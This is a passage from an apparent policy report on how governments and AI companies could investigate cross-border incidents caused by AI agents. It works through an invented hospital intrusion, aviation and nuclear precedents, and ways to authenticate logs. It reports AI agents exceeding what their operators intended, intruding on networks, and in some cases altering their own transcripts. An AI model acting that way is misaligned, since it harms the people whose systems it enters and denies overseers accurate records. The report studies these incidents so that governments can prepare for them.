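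The agencies' document is official and specific, but parts of it are open to challenge. It dates DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the copied models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek had published R1. The agencies may have made a drafting error or been referring to later updates of V3, and the discrepancy does not refute the wider accusation. But a government that wants to dismiss foreign evidence will look for such discrepancies. Even if Beijing knew about the copying, under the rules on state responsibility that alone would not make it responsible for the companies' conduct.

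The dispute makes American officials less likely to share full logs. METR had about 1,300 transcripts from the July intrusion. At one million tokens each, they would contain 1.3 billion tokens of detailed work by OpenAI's models, much of it by an unreleased model. An official who had just accused Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens would struggle to justify giving Beijing that many.

American officials would also ask what they would get in return. Caroline Zier leads national security strategic initiatives at OpenAI and was previously deputy chief of staff to the US defence secretary. At a conference on 2 November, she advised anyone in talks with China to weigh what they give away against what they can expect to learn. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the remark, citing the tech outlet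 Dataconomy. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping its logs private, but the concern is reasonable, because Chinese companies need approval to release data and an American company could not rely on their promises to reciprocate. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a finding by Concordia AI that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium expects Beijing to become secretive after a major AI incident, as it did over COVID-19. Her forecast is based on one precedent, though American negotiators may well share it.

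Chinese officials are also suspicious of American motives. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to four participants cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". More recently, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain Chinese technology, The Korea Times reports. An American request for a Chinese laboratory's logs would look suspicious for the same reason, even if Washington only wanted to know whether an AI agent had stopped.

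The best way to address both sides' fears is to keep the exchange small and equal. Each government could promise the other the same few details after the same kind of incident, which would leave little to copy and make it obvious if one side stopped contributing. In VOA's report on the US-China channel, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Small exchanges are easier to protect, but they give the receiving government less information to check.

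### Why a rival may not believe the records

Even if country A sends the log, officials in country B may suspect that somebody forged it, or that it is genuine but was chosen to hide other records. The second suspicion is harder to answer. If an intelligence service in country A attacked the hospital with one agent while the company ran 1,000 ordinary tests, country A could hand over only the test records, and all of them would pass inspection.

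Country B can check part of what it receives against the hospital's own servers. If the company's log contains the same commands at the same times, the company almost certainly ran the agent. But the logs would also match if the agent had been sent to attack the hospital. The evidence of intent is in the agent's instructions and the messages between the people who launched it, which never reached the hospital. This evidence is therefore the hardest for Country B to authenticate, although intent is what matters most to a cabinet considering retaliation.

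The copying dispute gives Beijing another reason to doubt American companies' logs. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the US agencies advised AI companies to vary their models' answers to suspected copiers, limit the depth of their reasoning, or switch these customers to a weaker model without telling them. These measures may well work against copying, but a Chinese investigator who has read the advice could reasonably ask whether an American company had also altered the reasoning text in a log. Investigators also cannot assume that the model a customer asked for is the one that answered.

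Cryptography can reduce some of these doubts. A hash held by an outsider already guards against later changes to a log, and a related method, the Merkle tree, lets a company reveal one entry and keep the others secret. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. A log of about a million entries takes 20 rounds, and the company can later prove that an entry was in the log by revealing it along with one hash for each round.

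That helps with secrecy, but the company would reveal the entries that helped its case, so it is safer to let the receiver choose. Suppose the company committed to the records of 1,000 runs and wants to hide 20 of them. If inspectors pick 50 runs at random, there is about a 35% chance that they miss all 20. If they pick 200, the chance falls to about 1%. However, random checks work only on records that the company committed to. They cannot reveal a run on a machine that was never connected to the logging system, or show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Zero-knowledge proofs, a more advanced method, could show that a secret log contains no connection to a second hospital without revealing anything else in it, but they have the same two limits.

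Outside inspectors can go further by questioning engineers, comparing the log with bills for computing time, and asking for records the company did not offer. METR discovered this way that its first set of transcripts was badly incomplete. But inspectors cannot prove that something did not happen. If an intelligence officer gave an engineer an order in person, there may be no record of it. Choosing the inspectors is also difficult, because Beijing would be unlikely to accept a team that an American company had invited, and Washington would worry about what a Chinese team might learn.

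People can disagree about an incident even when the records are genuine. In 2026 OpenAI's agents also targeted RubyGems, a store of software packages. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, the researchers who uncovered this said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". If an American company and outside researchers can disagree this much about whether an agent was harmful, rival governments could too.

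Country B does not need to be certain that the records are genuine. In the earlier calculation, records that withstood inspection made an attack much less likely, even though some attackers could produce convincing fakes. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the records would be to forge. A page of log entries is easy to invent, but a thousand long transcripts that agree with one another and with the victim's servers would be very hard to invent in a day. However, country A has the most reason to withhold a file of that size.

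### Half an hour, nine days, ten months

The last premise is about time. The table compares how fast an agent acts with how fast investigations and legal requests proceed. The first row comes from the invented hospital case.

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Hospital agent: from log-in to failure of the records system | 30 minutes |
| EU emergency order: deadline for the provider | 8 hours |
| July intrusion: from the first command on Hugging Face's servers to OpenAI's discovery of its role | 9 days |
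| Ordinary EU order: deadline for the provider | 10 days |
| July intrusion: from the first command to METR's report | 46 days |
| Mutual legal assistance: US average reported in 2013 | About 10 months |

Hugging Face's analysts recovered records of 7,677 actions the agents took on 11 July, or about 320 an hour. At that rate, agents would take more than 2,500 actions before the deadline of an eight-hour emergency order.

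Early evidence is also likely to change. OpenAI called its first public findings in July "preliminary" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*), and the number of agents involved came out only in late August. Such a correction is embarrassing between allies, but a rival may take it as proof that the first account was a lie. Country A therefore has a reason to wait until it is sure, and by then its evidence may come too late.

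Yet country B can protect its hospitals without the logs. Retaliation can usually wait, and governments have often delayed it. WannaCry spread in May 2017, and the United States did not publicly blame North Korea until that December. Logs that arrive after a week would be useless to the hospitals' technicians but could still prevent sanctions or a counterattack. Delay is most likely to be impossible when armed forces are already close to each other.

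### A military system near a rival's ships

In one of Ruhl's scenarios, an American autonomous system malfunctions or loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. Suppose, for example, that the system is an unmanned boat and it turns towards a Chinese destroyer ten nautical miles away. At 30 knots it will arrive in 20 minutes, and the destroyer's captain has to decide before then whether to fire.

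The US Navy may not have the log that explains the turn. If the boat has lost its radio link, the most recent entries exist only on board, and the Chinese navy could capture them along with the boat. In December 2016, a Chinese ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, and China returned it five days later. If the same happened with this boat, the US Navy would have to judge evidence that its rival had held.

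A private supplier may hold the rest, including the model's test results and the exact version. Engadget lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that now provide AI to the US military, and mentions a reported deal for xAI's Grok. It also reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons. OpenAI states that its contracts do not allow the military to use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast. If a company with such a rule found its model on the boat, it might consult its lawyers before helping the navy. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes how China also brings civilian AI companies into its military modernisation, so Beijing could face the same problem with a Chinese drone.

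The US government would have strong reasons to keep the logs secret. The logs could show how far the boat's sensors reach, how it recognises Chinese warships and which radio frequencies it uses. They might also reveal the fault, which the Chinese navy could then trigger on purpose. Even if the supplier wanted to explain the failure publicly, US export rules generally bar companies from giving China technical data on military equipment.

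A partial release would not prove much either. The destroyer's radar would record the boat's path, but a malfunction and a deliberate test of the ship's defences could produce the same path. Only the navy's classified records could show which had happened. But the navy could have edited them, and it would not let Chinese inspectors examine its computers. In any case, nobody could complete any of these steps in 20 minutes.

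An American officer might persuade the captain more by telling him over the radio that the boat is out of control, and that the United States will not treat its destruction as an attack, than by sending a document. An officer who had sent the boat on a mission would be reluctant to say this, so the offer is better evidence of an accident than a bare denial. It also reveals nothing about the boat's software. The offer is not proof, because a navy might sacrifice a cheap boat to learn how the destroyer fires. The logs would be useful later, when the two governments argued about compensation or about whether such patrols should continue.

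The Chinese ship incident was a different kind of military error, because the reason to use force came from AI and the people with weapons were American. The US military could check its own intelligence without a foreign government's help, and the check stopped the operation. Hindustan Times reports that, according to intelligence experts interviewed by CNN, different parts of the US government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying the results. Washington could adopt a common standard without China's cooperation.

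### Allies and rivals

The Medicare breach helps separate mistrust from procedural problems, because Australia is a close US ally. Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that Prime Minister Albanese was angry enough to phone Sam Altman personally, and that Altman said the agents "took actions we did not intend". There is no public sign that Australia suspected the US government of ordering the breach. Yet the warning took 84 days to reach the Australian government, so trust between the two countries had not made up for the lack of a procedure.

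Channel 4 News also asked two researchers how the United States and China would receive such an explanation from each other. Zilan Qian of the think tank GovAI said each side would need a way to convince the other that its agents had acted on their own. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought the danger was greater between countries with little trust, because people would not know whether they were seeing a faulty model or a deliberate act.

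| Premise | Between allies | Between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the records | Direct legal orders can help, but may not reach a foreign company's own tests | State approval, and refusals on security grounds |
| Willingness to release them | Trade secrets, legal risk and embarrassment | The same, plus fear of copying and of exposing military or intelligence secrets |
| Authentication | Ordinary technical checks usually suffice | Suspicion of forged or selected records |
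| Time | Late discovery by the company, and no agreed contact | The same, plus slow political approval and unanswered calls |

Better procedures would remove most of the obstacles in the middle column. They would help rivals too, but would leave much of the second and third premises unresolved. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, is more optimistic. He told The Straits Times that the two governments do not need to trust each other before setting up an alert system, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. He also said that named contacts and agreed procedures would help to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis. He is probably right that they would help to clarify facts. If an American agent were inside a Chinese hospital's network and Washington said the run had ended, Beijing could check by watching whether the commands stopped, but it has no comparable test for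 a statement about intentions.

Greater trust alone would not be enough. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore doubts the proposed US-China system will do much to reduce competition, because companies on both sides will keep seeking an advantage. The Straits Times also reports that the private sector has no role in the plan so far, although companies would have to supply most of the evidence.

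## Joint investigation arrangements and a worked crisis

For decades, aircraft manufacturers have taken part in international crash inquiries, where governments and private engineers examine evidence together under rules they had all accepted before the crash. In two cases under these rules, the country that held the evidence had shot the aircraft down. Nuclear safety and cybersecurity have narrower arrangements.

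### How Annex 13 divides an inquiry

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, oversees the system. As ICAO's *Accident Investigation* explains, Article 26 of the Chicago Convention requires a country to open an inquiry when a foreign aircraft has an accident on its territory involving death, serious injury or a serious technical defect. ICAO's *Annex 13*, which supplements the convention, sets out how to run the inquiry and which other countries may join.

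| State | Meaning in aviation | Nearest equivalent in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Where the accident happens | Country B |
| Registry | Whose register lists the aircraft | None, because nobody registers AI agents |
| Operator | Where the airline has its main place of business | Country A, home of the deployer |
| Design | Home of the company that designed the aircraft | Country A, home of the developer |
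| Manufacture | Home of the company that assembled it | Unclear; perhaps the country where the developer trained the model |

The state of occurrence runs the inquiry unless it delegates the work. Each of the other four states may appoint a representative, who can examine the wreckage, attend the reading of the flight recorders, receive the documents and join the discussion of causes. A country whose citizens died can send an expert. Any country whose facilities the aircraft used before the accident must hand over relevant information. This rule would fit country C and its rented machines.

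Companies join the investigation through their governments. The airline, the designer and the manufacturer propose advisers, who work under their own country's representative. A Boeing engineer can therefore study wreckage abroad without Boeing having to negotiate access, and the local investigator stays in charge.

The state of occurrence must send its first notice quickly, even if some facts are missing. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, gives the later deadlines. Investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days of an accident that attracts heightened public attention, and a final report within 12 months if possible. Participating states get 30 days to comment on the draft, and the final report should include any comments the investigators reject.

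The inquiry's only purpose is to prevent more accidents. Courts and regulators that want to assign blame must hold separate proceedings. This rule dates from 1994, according to the foreword to an older edition of ICAO's *Annex 13*. Investigators normally keep cockpit recordings and witness statements out of those proceedings, because people who feared prosecution might stop talking. A court can still seek a record from whoever originally held it. If investigators suspect sabotage, they must alert the security authorities at once.

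Nobody can enforce these provisions against an unwilling government. A state may depart from most of them if it notifies ICAO, and a foreign government that takes over a neglected inquiry does not automatically get access to the wreckage.

### Korean Air Lines 007 and Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Alaska to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Moscow first said that the aircraft had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. Five days later it admitted shooting the plane down but maintained that the flight had been a spying mission.

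Soviet crews recovered the flight recorders within about two months. The leadership kept this secret, partly because the tapes did not support its account, and Soviet ships kept pretending to search. ICAO's inquiry that year had to reconstruct the flight without the recordings. President Boris Yeltsin released the internal memos in 1992, and Russia gave ICAO the tapes in January 1993, more than nine years after the crash. ICAO then concluded that the crew had flown on a constant compass heading without noticing the error. The Soviet government had held good evidence that the intrusion was an accident, but it had already committed itself to the explanation that it was deliberate.

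Country B could end up in the same position. If it retaliated on the first day and then found hospital logs that pointed to an accident, it would have a reason to hide them.

The second case began on 8 January 2020, when Iranian forces fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran blamed a technical fault for three days, then admitted that its forces had shot the aircraft down by mistake. By then Canada's prime minister had said publicly that intelligence pointed to an Iranian missile.

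Because the crash happened in Iran, Annex 13 put Iran in charge of investigating what its own armed forces had done. Ukraine took part as the state of registry and operator, and the United States as the state of design and manufacture. In July 2020, more than six months after the crash, French investigators read the recorders in Paris with representatives of several countries present. Iran's final report in March 2021 blamed an air defence crew that had misaligned its equipment and mistaken the airliner for a threat. Canada and Ukraine rejected the report as incomplete. A Canadian team later found no evidence that anyone had planned the attack, but held Iran responsible for recklessness. In 2023, four countries took Iran to the International Court of Justice.

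The rules worked better in 2020 than in 1983. Foreign experts heard the recordings within months, and Iran probably found a laboratory in a third country easier to accept than an American one. But investigators could not learn from a flight recorder why someone on the ground fired a missile. That evidence was in military records that Iran controlled. Similarly, investigators could not tell from a log of the hospital agent's commands whether an intelligence officer had asked for the test.

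The comparison with AI fails in other ways too. After a crash, the recorders are usually in the wreckage, where the state of occurrence can collect them. In the hospital case, country B would lead the inquiry, but the company in country A would hold the model log. Some of OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts, which an airline crew can't do with flight data. An agent may also still be running when the inquiry starts, so a report after 30 days would come far too late. A developer also risks more by opening the records of an unreleased model than a manufacturer does by explaining an airliner it already sells worldwide.

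### Nuclear accidents and computer emergencies

The Soviet Union was also slow to tell other countries about Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow announced the accident two days later, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a country whose accident could affect other states to tell them, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, what happened, when and where. The country must then send details such as the likely cause, the amount of radioactive material released and the weather, and answer requests for more.

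Three features of the convention would suit AI. The duty to notify covers accidents at private companies, every member names a contact point that is always available, and the first notice can be sent before the cause is confirmed. Governments can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, so the convention has the same gap for military systems as most AI proposals.

However, other countries can detect a radiation release without being told. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals, although Russia denied being the source. No such network would have detected the Medicare breach, which Australia missed for almost three months. Governments also license nuclear plants and know where they are, but country A has no list of the companies running agents at 02:10. A treaty requiring country A to report would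 achieve little unless companies also had to inform country A.

Computer emergency response teams deal with each other directly rather than through ministers. The first opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program disrupted thousands of computers. Most countries now have a national team, and hundreds of teams belong to a global forum called FIRST. They exchange suspicious internet addresses, malicious files and software fixes, and label their messages to show with whom the recipient may share them. They can often help with an incident without knowing who was responsible for it.

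These teams are the closest model for the first hours of the hospital case, because a technician in country B could send an address to a counterpart in country C without waiting for an ambassador. Chinese, Japanese and South Korean teams have taken part in the same regional drills despite their governments' disputes. But politics can still interfere, as when FIRST suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export controls.

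The teams' methods work less well for AI agents. Teams often recognise an attack by a file or address that has appeared elsewhere, but an agent can write new commands for each target, so traces from one hospital may not match those at the next. Teams also usually have no power to make a developer open its logs.

### What earlier crises had in place

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) draws on published work and interviews with experts to examine how three crises shaped the rules that followed. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries rescued banks within weeks and later tightened the rules. They already had the powers and staff to act, and every major economy was losing money at once. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

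The response to the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 was looser. Private companies and Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre shared information informally, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. The attack disrupted more than a third of the health service's trusts in England. Some trusts had shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not arrived in time. Britain reorganised its response to cyber emergencies afterwards, but little changed internationally, because no international body had the authority to act.

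COVID-19 was far worse than either, yet it produced few lasting arrangements. Governments argued about where the virus came from and competed for vaccines, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice. Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers alike, experts already have authority in the field, and suitable institutions exist.

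By that standard, the hospital case would be a poor starting point for a new agreement. Like WannaCry, it is narrow and technical, but it harms only country B, and the dispute over responsibility would resemble the one over the origins of COVID-19. This is a reason to agree on the procedure beforehand. However, the study's conclusions rest on three very different cases, and WannaCry ended partly through luck. The conclusions also concern reform after a crisis more than decisions during one.

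### Planning for capabilities

In an August 2026 paper, Mengesha and colleagues ask what a government must be able to do in a wide range of emergencies, without trying to predict which will happen. They divide AI emergencies into four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. Within each class, they define three yes-or-no features and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. For cyber threats, the features are whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many actors have the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. In the hospital case, the harm would be unintended and the AI would be acting without human approval.

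The team describes each capability as an action and a target. Here, for example, "contain" and "deployment" would mean cutting off the agent. Raters first decide whether a scenario calls for the capability, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can apply different priorities to the same ratings, for example by choosing only capabilities that help without doing serious harm.

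The full exercise would need ratings for 1,820 pairs of capability and scenario, far more than the pilot covered. The pilot estimated the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could arrange on the spot. The estimate was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyber threats. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 rated capabilities had no substitute.

Mobilising institutions was a leading option under most priorities, but it fell sharply when the team counted only capabilities that could decide the outcome. It was decisive in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed system. So a government should name a lead agency, but that agency also needs someone who can stop the AI agent. These percentages are only indicative, because the researchers did the rating themselves and assumed a generally competent government without checking which capabilities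 any real government has.

### A procedure agreed among companies and governments

Simon, who works in security at Microsoft, argues that AI laboratories, cloud providers and regulators should agree a common procedure before the next incident. It would set out which incidents to report, how to preserve evidence and the terms of access for independent investigators. He also favours a designated authority to coordinate the response, as in his earlier work on large cyberattacks. A company's own policy, such as the one OpenAI wrote in September, would not bind the other organisations involved in an incident.

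His precedent is a simulated earthquake in which Israeli and Jordanian responders worked together across the border. Experts from both sides developed a joint procedure for using social media in such an emergency. The team that used social media found 95.45% of the simulated casualties, and the team that used only conventional methods found 86.36%. Those figures would fit 21 and 19 casualties out of 22, so the difference may have been only two people.

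The exercise is a useful example of neighbours with a difficult history agreeing on practical steps. But it tested a way of finding casualties, and neither country suspected the other of causing the earthquake. Companies would also have much more to lose by opening their logs than rescuers did by sharing locations. Simon's employer, a large cloud provider, would be subject to any such procedure, so outsiders should help draft it.

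### Six components to prepare

These proposals and precedents point to six components that governments could prepare now. None has faced a real AI incident crisis between rival states.

The easiest arrangement is to name a lead agency in advance, which might have spared Australia much of its internal delay after the Medicare breach. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a report on a meeting of 36 experts in London in December 2025, finds that AI safety institutes have the expertise but regulators have the authority. Asia Society described the same gap in Washington and Beijing. The lead agency should therefore have an agreement with its country's safety institute that lets it call on the institute's staff at night.

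Companies also need contacts on call who can suspend a run without waiting for a manager. Chatham House recommends emergency channels between governments and companies, including suppliers as well as AI laboratories. The first message should contain details that the recipient can search for, because the early contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face in July showed that an open line is not enough.

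A preservation order would require a company to keep its records while governments argued about access. Preservation is easier to agree on than disclosure because the company does not have to show the records to anyone. A hostile state could misuse such orders to freeze a rival's computers, so an order to suspend machines should specify which ones and expire after perhaps 72 hours unless a court or regulator renews it.

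Independent investigators with agreed access are the most valuable component and the hardest to arrange. Annex 13 gives air investigators unrestricted access to evidence, whereas OpenAI largely set the terms for METR. Chatham House's suggestion to start with rapid-response teams among allies that already share intelligence is realistic, but it leaves out the rivals who most need a trusted finding. The United States and China could each approve a list of investigators from third countries before an incident, when neither knows which of them will be the suspect.

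Protected disclosure would let a company tell investigators about its mistakes without supplying evidence for a lawsuit against itself. The experts in London thought no single way of encouraging disclosure would be enough, and some wanted exemptions from competition law so that developers could warn each other. Aviation's compromise seems sensible because it protects what people tell the inquiry but lets courts seek the original records elsewhere. Under that arrangement, hospital patients could still sue the company over its mistake.

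The last component is joint exercises. The Future Society found that many organisations have response plans they have never tried, and that staff may have forgotten their training. An exercise can reveal that a company's contact number is out of date, or that a provider's staff cannot freeze a machine without deleting its disk. There is little evidence on how much exercises improve the response to AI incidents, but they cost little compared with a crisis.

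Specialists in AI security seem to agree with parts of this list. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts. Incident sharing ranked second for importance, and response playbooks ranked third for cost-effectiveness. The sample was small, and some of the researchers work for companies that sell related services.

### The hospital with only a phone line

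In the following timeline for the invented hospital case, governments A, B and C can telephone one another at any hour but have agreed on nothing else. The timeline counts hours from 02:40, when the records system fails.

| Hour | Who knows what | Who may release it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital sees foreign log-ins and a failed system; nobody in A has noticed the run | The hospital, for its own logs | Technicians reinstall the servers and erase the traces |
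| 3 | B has traced the addresses to the provider in C; C's government does not know the customer | The provider, which wants a court order first | The agent enters another hospital |
| 9 | The provider has closed the account after a routine abuse complaint, and the commands have stopped | The provider, still waiting for an order | The provider's software deletes the rented machines |
| 20 | A newspaper names the company in A as the customer; A's duty officer has heard of no such test and says so | The company, which has not yet found the run | B takes honest ignorance for a lie |
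| 40 | The company has found the run and told its lawyers and A's government | The company, because A has no power to demand the log | The lawyers approve a short summary and hold back the log |
| 72 | A has told B that a test went wrong; B has only the summary and its own evidence | The company | B's cabinet decides on sanctions without seeing the instructions |

Nobody lies in this version, but the officer in country A gives an answer at hour 20 and has to withdraw it at hour 40. A bare denial is already weak evidence, and one that changes within a day is weaker. The phone line still helps somewhat, because country B knows whom to ask and can set a deadline for the records. But country A cannot make the company meet that deadline, and the rented machines no longer exist.

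The hospital may have recovered by then, since its technicians can restore the records from a backup. But they do not know whether the agent entered other networks, so other hospitals stay on alert longer than necessary.

### The hospital with the arrangements in place

Suppose the three countries and their companies had agreed on all six components a year earlier and practised twice. The agent still breaks in at 02:10 and the records system still fails at 02:40, because none of the components prevents a badly configured test.

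| Hour | Who knows what | Who may release it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hospital knows what it knew before, and calls B's lead agency | The hospital | Technicians under pressure forget to copy the server's memory |
| 1 | B's agency has the addresses, times and stolen account name, and sends them to C's agency and the provider | B's agency, without a minister's approval | A time-zone error points to another customer's machines |
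| 2 | The provider has suspended the machines with their memory intact and alerted its customer in A | The provider may contact the customer but not yet name it to B | The company's contact does not answer |
| 5 | The company has matched the details to its test and told A's agency, which tells B | The company, under protected disclosure; A's agency, for an agreed list of details | The first account contains errors |
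| 12 | The provider counts 212 outgoing connections, but the company's log lists 209; the other three went to a clinic in B | The provider, for addresses and times | The agent has left a user account at the clinic |
| 30 | Investigators from the agreed list are reading the full log and questioning the engineers | The investigators, for findings but not trade secrets | A and B disagree about who should lead the team |
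| 72 | The investigators report that the instructions named only the simulated network, and that the three sets of records match after correction | The investigators, without needing A's approval | Someone in A's government may have arranged the test and left no record |

The agent stops at hour 2 instead of hour 9, and the frozen machines preserve evidence that the provider deleted in the other version. In its first message, Country A can also send the start and end times of the run, the addresses the agent contacted and a hash of the full log. Country B can check the times against the hospital's servers within minutes.

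The missing connections at hour 12 could have caused a new crisis if country B had found the clinic by itself and concluded that country A was hiding a second target. Because the provider's count arrives through the agreed procedure, the company can look for a logging fault, and country B can search the clinic's network before the account the agent left behind does any harm.

By hour 72, country B has records that outsiders have inspected, which are much better evidence of an accident than a denial would be. Country B's police can still investigate the company for negligence, but they would have to get their own copies of the records and could not use the engineers' statements to the safety investigators as evidence.

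The arrangements would work less well if country A's intelligence service had ordered the intrusion. The service could use a front company whose contact never answers, or give the investigators a convincing story about a failed test. Country B would still have some reason for suspicion if a call went unanswered at hour 2 or a log was missing at hour 30, because an honest company that had practised the procedure would probably have answered the call and produced the log.

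If countries A and B were rivals, the plan would be most likely to break down at hour 30, when foreign investigators ask to enter the company's offices. Country B would then have to rely on the hospital's logs, the details from hour 5 and the suspended machines. Those machines are in country C, so country A cannot alter them without the provider's help. Investigators in country C could examine the agent's software and any instructions still in memory.
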